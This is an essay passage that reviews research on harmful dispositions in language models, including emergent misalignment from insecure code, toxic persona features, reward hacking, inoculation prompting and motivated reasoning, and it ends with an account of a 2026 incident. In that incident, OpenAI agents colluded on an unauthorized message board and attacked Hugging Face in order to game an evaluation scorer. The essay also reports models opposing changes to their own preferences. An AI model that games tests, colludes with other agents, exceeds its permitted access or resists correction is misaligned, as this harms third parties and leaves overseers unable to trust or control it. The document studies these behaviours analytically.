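All three mayors drive the refugees out while they fear spies, and all three could sincerely say they are protecting the town. Once they learn the truth, only the sympathetic mayor lets the refugees stay. His harmful preference was coherent, because it followed from what he believed, but it wasn't reflectively stable. The indifferent mayor now has very little reason to drive them out, but 20 is enough, because learning the truth gave him no sympathy to weigh against it.

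Himmler gave examples of both problems at Posen. He told the generals that Germans had a right to kill a people that wanted to kill them. If someone had convinced him that there was no Jewish plot, he would have lost that reason for the murders. But he also said that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed from exhaustion while digging an antitank ditch, it interested him only insofar as the ditch got finished. He recognized the women's exhaustion, and learning that there was no Jewish plot would not have helped them.

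Correcting false beliefs about the Jews might not have saved them either. People can hate first and find reasons afterward. One of the police pamphlets claimed both that Jews kept their own race pure and that they attacked other races by mixing with them. A reader who could believe both claims probably wouldn't have stopped hating Jews when somebody disproved one. If he would have looked for a new accusation even after losing both beliefs, then his hatred didn't depend on them, and they were excuses for a hatred he already had.

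## Language models trained into harmful behavior

Nobody could correct all of Himmler's false beliefs and then check whether he still wanted to kill people. Researchers can run something closer to that experiment on language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can take a model that predicts people's words fairly well, train it to behave harmfully, measure how far the harmful behavior spreads, and try to train it away. But a model might produce cruel sentences without wanting anything.

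### Whether language models prefer anything

A language model learns to predict text people have written, and its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. On one view, it has no values and only repeats opinions from its training text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by checking whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

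The largest models had circular preferences among three outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, less than 1 percent of the time. Choosing at random would produce such circles a quarter of the time. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

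Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference when asked directly. They got this figure by fitting a curve to many separate choices. The curve gives the utility of *N* lives from a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. For example, if *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan, then one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

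An agent with these weights is unfair to Americans but not malevolent toward them, since it would still rather save an American than not. The paper also describes some models as "anti-aligned with specific individuals", which sounds closer to giving those people a negative weight.

Critics doubt that the numbers measure the models' preferences. The questions presented each option as an observation about the world, so a model might have been guessing what else the observation implied. When one critic reworded the questions to say that only one of the two outcomes could happen, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences among nationalities.

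Models' preferences also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared them across contexts such as a school, a vlog and Reddit. The order in which models ranked outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school setting, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region. In most other settings, it did so for none of the regions.

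A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one utility ranking for each subject predicted 94.4 percent of the remaining choices made by seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. But these preferences failed to work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites other work that inferred preferences from models' actions and found only moderate coherence.

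Models' answers to a questionnaire can therefore be close to formally coherent, but this doesn't show that the models want anything. An actor who knew Iago well could answer 500 questions as Iago would without wishing anyone harm. It is safer to speak of a model's harmful *disposition*, meaning a tendency to produce harmful answers or actions, and to leave open whether a desire lies behind it.

### What insecure code did

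In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. None of the examples mentioned hurting anyone.

Afterward, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment* and saw it in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

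*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of harmful answers as 20 percent on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 percent on a list of 48 they had fixed in advance.

Betley's team also trained a model on the same flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. This model also learned to write insecure code, but most of the malice disappeared. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the malice. It seems to depend on what the code suggests about whoever would write it, since a teacher and a saboteur might both write the same faulty program.

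Later experiments mostly confirm the effect but show how much it varies. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight publicly downloadable models on 13 sets of harmful training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 test items, leaving out any item on the same subject as the training data. Models trained on the same requests with good answers showed almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the harm. Two models with the same overall rate of bad behavior could misbehave in quite different ways.

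The classroom result looks less secure. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, training on insecure code led to harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while training on the classroom version led to more, 4.5 to 8.0 percent. A more sensitive measurement did find the expected difference, with the first step of training on insecure code pushing the model toward harmful answers slightly more than the first step on the classroom version. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in which emergent misalignment largely failed to appear in open-weight models.

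### A villain already in the model

If the training examples contain only bad code, the malice must come from somewhere else. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for its source inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate *features*, each of which tends to become active for a particular kind of text.

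The researchers compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, out of about 2.1 million. They then artificially strengthened each one to see how it affected the model's behavior. Ten had an especially strong effect on harmful behavior. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was usually active when the model read toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the harmful versions behave better.

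Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, including villains. Activating a villain character more strongly makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such examples strengthens that character, and the model then also answers questions about money and politics as the villain would. They found a hint of this in the written reasoning of another model, o3-mini. After they rewarded it for incorrect answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

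In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62 percent of its answers harmful. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the harmful character before any harmful training. He gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how the speaker was described. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated subject areas, found that they largely overlapped, and then removed or added the shared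 part.

| Treatment | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the shared part removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random part of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the shared part added | up to 45.4% |

This is good evidence that the model's representation of a reckless speaker helps produce the harm. But removing that representation also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and Nadaf concedes that the model may have lost its ability to represent any character.

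The toxic persona makes GPT-4o sound comically evil, which suggests that the model, unlike Caligula, is producing what a stock villain would say and not working out how to make someone suffer. Researchers could test whether such a model wants suffering by offering it a trade, as economists do with people, and checking whether it would leave a user worse off even if that meant giving up something it otherwise chooses.

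It is also unclear whether the model understands people as well after harmful fine-tuning as it did before. A writer needs some idea of what frightens a victim to create a convincing villain, so a model that learned about villains from stories also learned a good deal about their victims. But the fine-tuning might damage what it learned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines whether such training also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

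The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires, in the role of each character, just as it did before. If the assistant still turned harmful, the harm wouldn't depend on losing track of what different people are like. If it stayed harmless, that would be some evidence from machines that cruelty needs ignorance, although the extra training might have prevented the harm for other reasons.

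### Narrow harm and general harm

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a general harmful disposition is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. They could produce a model that confined its harm to one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behavior on others. Someone might expect the opposite, because a model trained to give bad medical advice could become bad at medicine and stay decent about everything else, which seems like the smaller change.

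The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training examples, and training is meant to reduce it. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum critique of this research, Soligo and Turner's team found that the generally harmful solution consistently had a lower loss on the narrow task. They also reported that it held up better when they disturbed what the model had learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) independently searched for narrow alternatives by varying the training schedule. They found no strong case of a model that had learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

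These findings count against the idea that harmful dispositions are inherently unstable, because harmfulness trained in one area spreads to others, and the general version is more stable than the narrow one. If harmfulness conflicted with everything else a model had learned about people, training should confine it to the original area, where it at least reduces the loss. One explanation for the spread is that "be the sort of speaker who gives bad advice" is a simpler lesson than "give bad advice about medicine and be considerate about everything else".

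But the comparison covers two kinds of harmfulness, both learned from examples that reward harm. It doesn't show whether a harmful disposition is more stable than a kind one, or whether it would last if the model were then trained on ordinary conversations.

The answers were far from consistent. Even on the eight selected questions, Betley's models gave acceptable answers most of the time, and Zhang and colleagues describe the harm as broad but uneven across questions. Suppose we treated each answer as a choice between harming and not harming, and fitted a utility function as Mazeika's team did. The fit would show a preference for harm only if the model chose harm more than half the time. A model that chose harm 20 percent of the time would be fitted as preferring not to harm, with some noise.

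The model may not have a single preference. It writes each answer by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, so fine-tuning could make a villainous character more likely to speak without removing the helpful assistant. The villain might be perfectly consistent whenever he appears, so a model that gives harmful answers only some of the time doesn't necessarily contain a villain whose wish to harm is weak or wavering.

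### How easily further training removes it

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a little more training could reverse most of the harmful behavior. They took the GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.1 percent. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behavior didn't fully return to their original level, and the researchers warn that other forms of misalignment may be harder to remove.

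In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behavior, and the model then seemed to resist becoming harmful a second time. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model harmful again.

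Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for both emergent misalignment and its reversal is fragile. Their warning is fair for experiments with mismatched data. But Nadaf points out that Rao's team found the mismatch in safe answers generated for their own experiment, so it doesn't directly undermine the OpenAI result.

Editing the model after training is much less effective than training it again. Nadaf tried three ways of altering the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but none removed the harmful disposition. Suppressing the reckless speaker while the trained model answered removed only about a third of the harm.

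Even when a harmful disposition is easy to reverse, that doesn't show it was incoherent. The 120 examples of secure code changed the model's behavior directly, much as the brain surgery Pearce imagines might change a sadist, without teaching it anything about the people it had advised to hurt themselves. The model's original helpfulness was also easy to reverse, since training on 6,000 faulty programs had been enough to make it harmful.

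Mazeika and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about reflective stability. They asked models to rank possible futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, and found that larger models were more opposed to such changes, particularly when the preference was strong. This is what we would expect from the usual argument about Gandhi's pill. But the finding concerns models' ordinary preferences and what they say about changing them, and developers can retrain a model regardless of what it says.

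### When the bad behavior has permission

The classroom version of the insecure code suggests that an innocent purpose changes what a model learns from an act. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found the same with cheating. They trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by exploiting flaws in the automatic tests, a practice known as *reward hacking*. The model learned to cheat, and it also began cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage other work.

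When the researchers described the exploits as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehavior. Similarly, we would worry less about someone who practices picking locks to become a locksmith than about someone who practices on the same locks to become a burglar.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied this method more generally. In a simple case, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. If each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when the instruction was absent, but often still used capitals. The instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish during training, so training changed its usual language less.

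Tan and colleagues used the same approach to limit emergent misalignment. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that had each produced it. Two sets contained bad behavior (insecure code and reward hacking), while the third only expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. When the instruction was removed after training, the models were much less malicious, though each kept the narrow habit it had learned. An irrelevant instruction didn't help, and neither did one that described the coding task without mentioning the errors.

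Tan and colleagues think this instruction works because it makes the behavior less surprising. Once the model is told the assistant is evil, bad code is what it would predict, so it doesn't have to become more evil by default to predict the next example. The instruction doesn't make the behavior innocent, and if models were judging whether an act was wrong, calling it evil ought to have made matters worse.

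Permission often has the opposite effect on people. The policemen at Józefów could tell themselves that whoever gave the orders was responsible, and many of them later found killing easier, perhaps because they still had that excuse in the next village. Researchers, by contrast, remove the instruction once a model's training ends.

The harmful disposition doesn't always vanish, either. Tan's team could still bring out broad misbehavior in models that had received the protective instruction, for example by telling them "You write insecure code". In those cases the instruction seems only to have tied the disposition to certain cues.

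### Reasoning toward a trained answer

A cruel person who accepts decent principles often needs an excuse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, created a similar conflict in Llama 3 8B, a small language model. They trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as by explaining how to rob a bank. They then gave it a set of principles, called a constitution, that required it to consider the risks of a request and avoid harm.

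As training went on, the model followed the principles less and its reasoning became more strained. In one case it argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would make people angry and raise awareness, which would help fight racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's.

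This looks like self-deception, much like the mine owner's when he takes one reassuring letter as proof that his mine is safe. But the same thing happened where no harm was involved. Howe and Carroll trained other models to recommend immediate or delayed payments, or safe or risky bets, and then gave them principles that favored the opposite choice. These models also twisted the principles to fit what they had learned, although there was no suffering for them to hide from themselves.

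The experiment may also have encouraged the model to make excuses, because the instructions for the choices about payments and bets asked which answer it thought correct before it worked through the principles. The models complied more often with stricter instructions, but the decline remained in most settings. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on a single small model.

They distinguish two flaws in written reasoning. It is *unfaithful* if it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer, and *motivated* if that process was slanted toward a conclusion chosen in advance. Reasoning can be both motivated and faithful, as when someone honestly reports their own bad argument.

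Self-deception requires the second failure, along with a slanted belief that the agent holds because it is welcome. The text alone can't establish this. Training had made the harmful answer likely, and the instructions called for a discussion of principles, so a good predictor of text would connect the two. A lawyer can do the same for a client she believes is guilty without deceiving herself. The comparison with the mine owner would be much stronger if researchers could find the model's estimate of how dangerous a request was and show that it fell when the model had to justify complying.

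Models also don't seem to pick up this habit simply by imitating people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of slanted political reasoning and found that models without an assigned personality didn't reproduce the human pattern. Slanted reasoning can mislead other models. Howe and Carroll used a small model as a monitor, and it sometimes identified a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning.

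### Harm as a means in the Hugging Face incident

In most of these experiments, researchers set out to make a model behave badly. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to do well on a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days.

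The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit security flaws, and an automated program scored their work. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the discussion on the message board was about how to trick this scorer into passing them on challenges that seemed impossible. According to the investigators, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

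If that is right, the agents, like the burglar who hits a night watchman, had a harmful preference but not a malevolent one. They would presumably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face if the details of the scorer had been freely available.

The agents that took part may still have known they were doing something wrong. At least one agent refused and described another's conduct as malicious, so a system in much the same position could recognize the problem. The others may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and given it too little weight.

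The investigation can't settle which. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research says nearly all the data they analyzed came from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack. Much of their evidence about the agents' motives is text the agents wrote, and such text can be slanted, as it was in Howe and Carroll's models.

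A spiteful agent would have kept damaging Hugging Face after learning all it needed about the scorer, even if doing so lowered its score.
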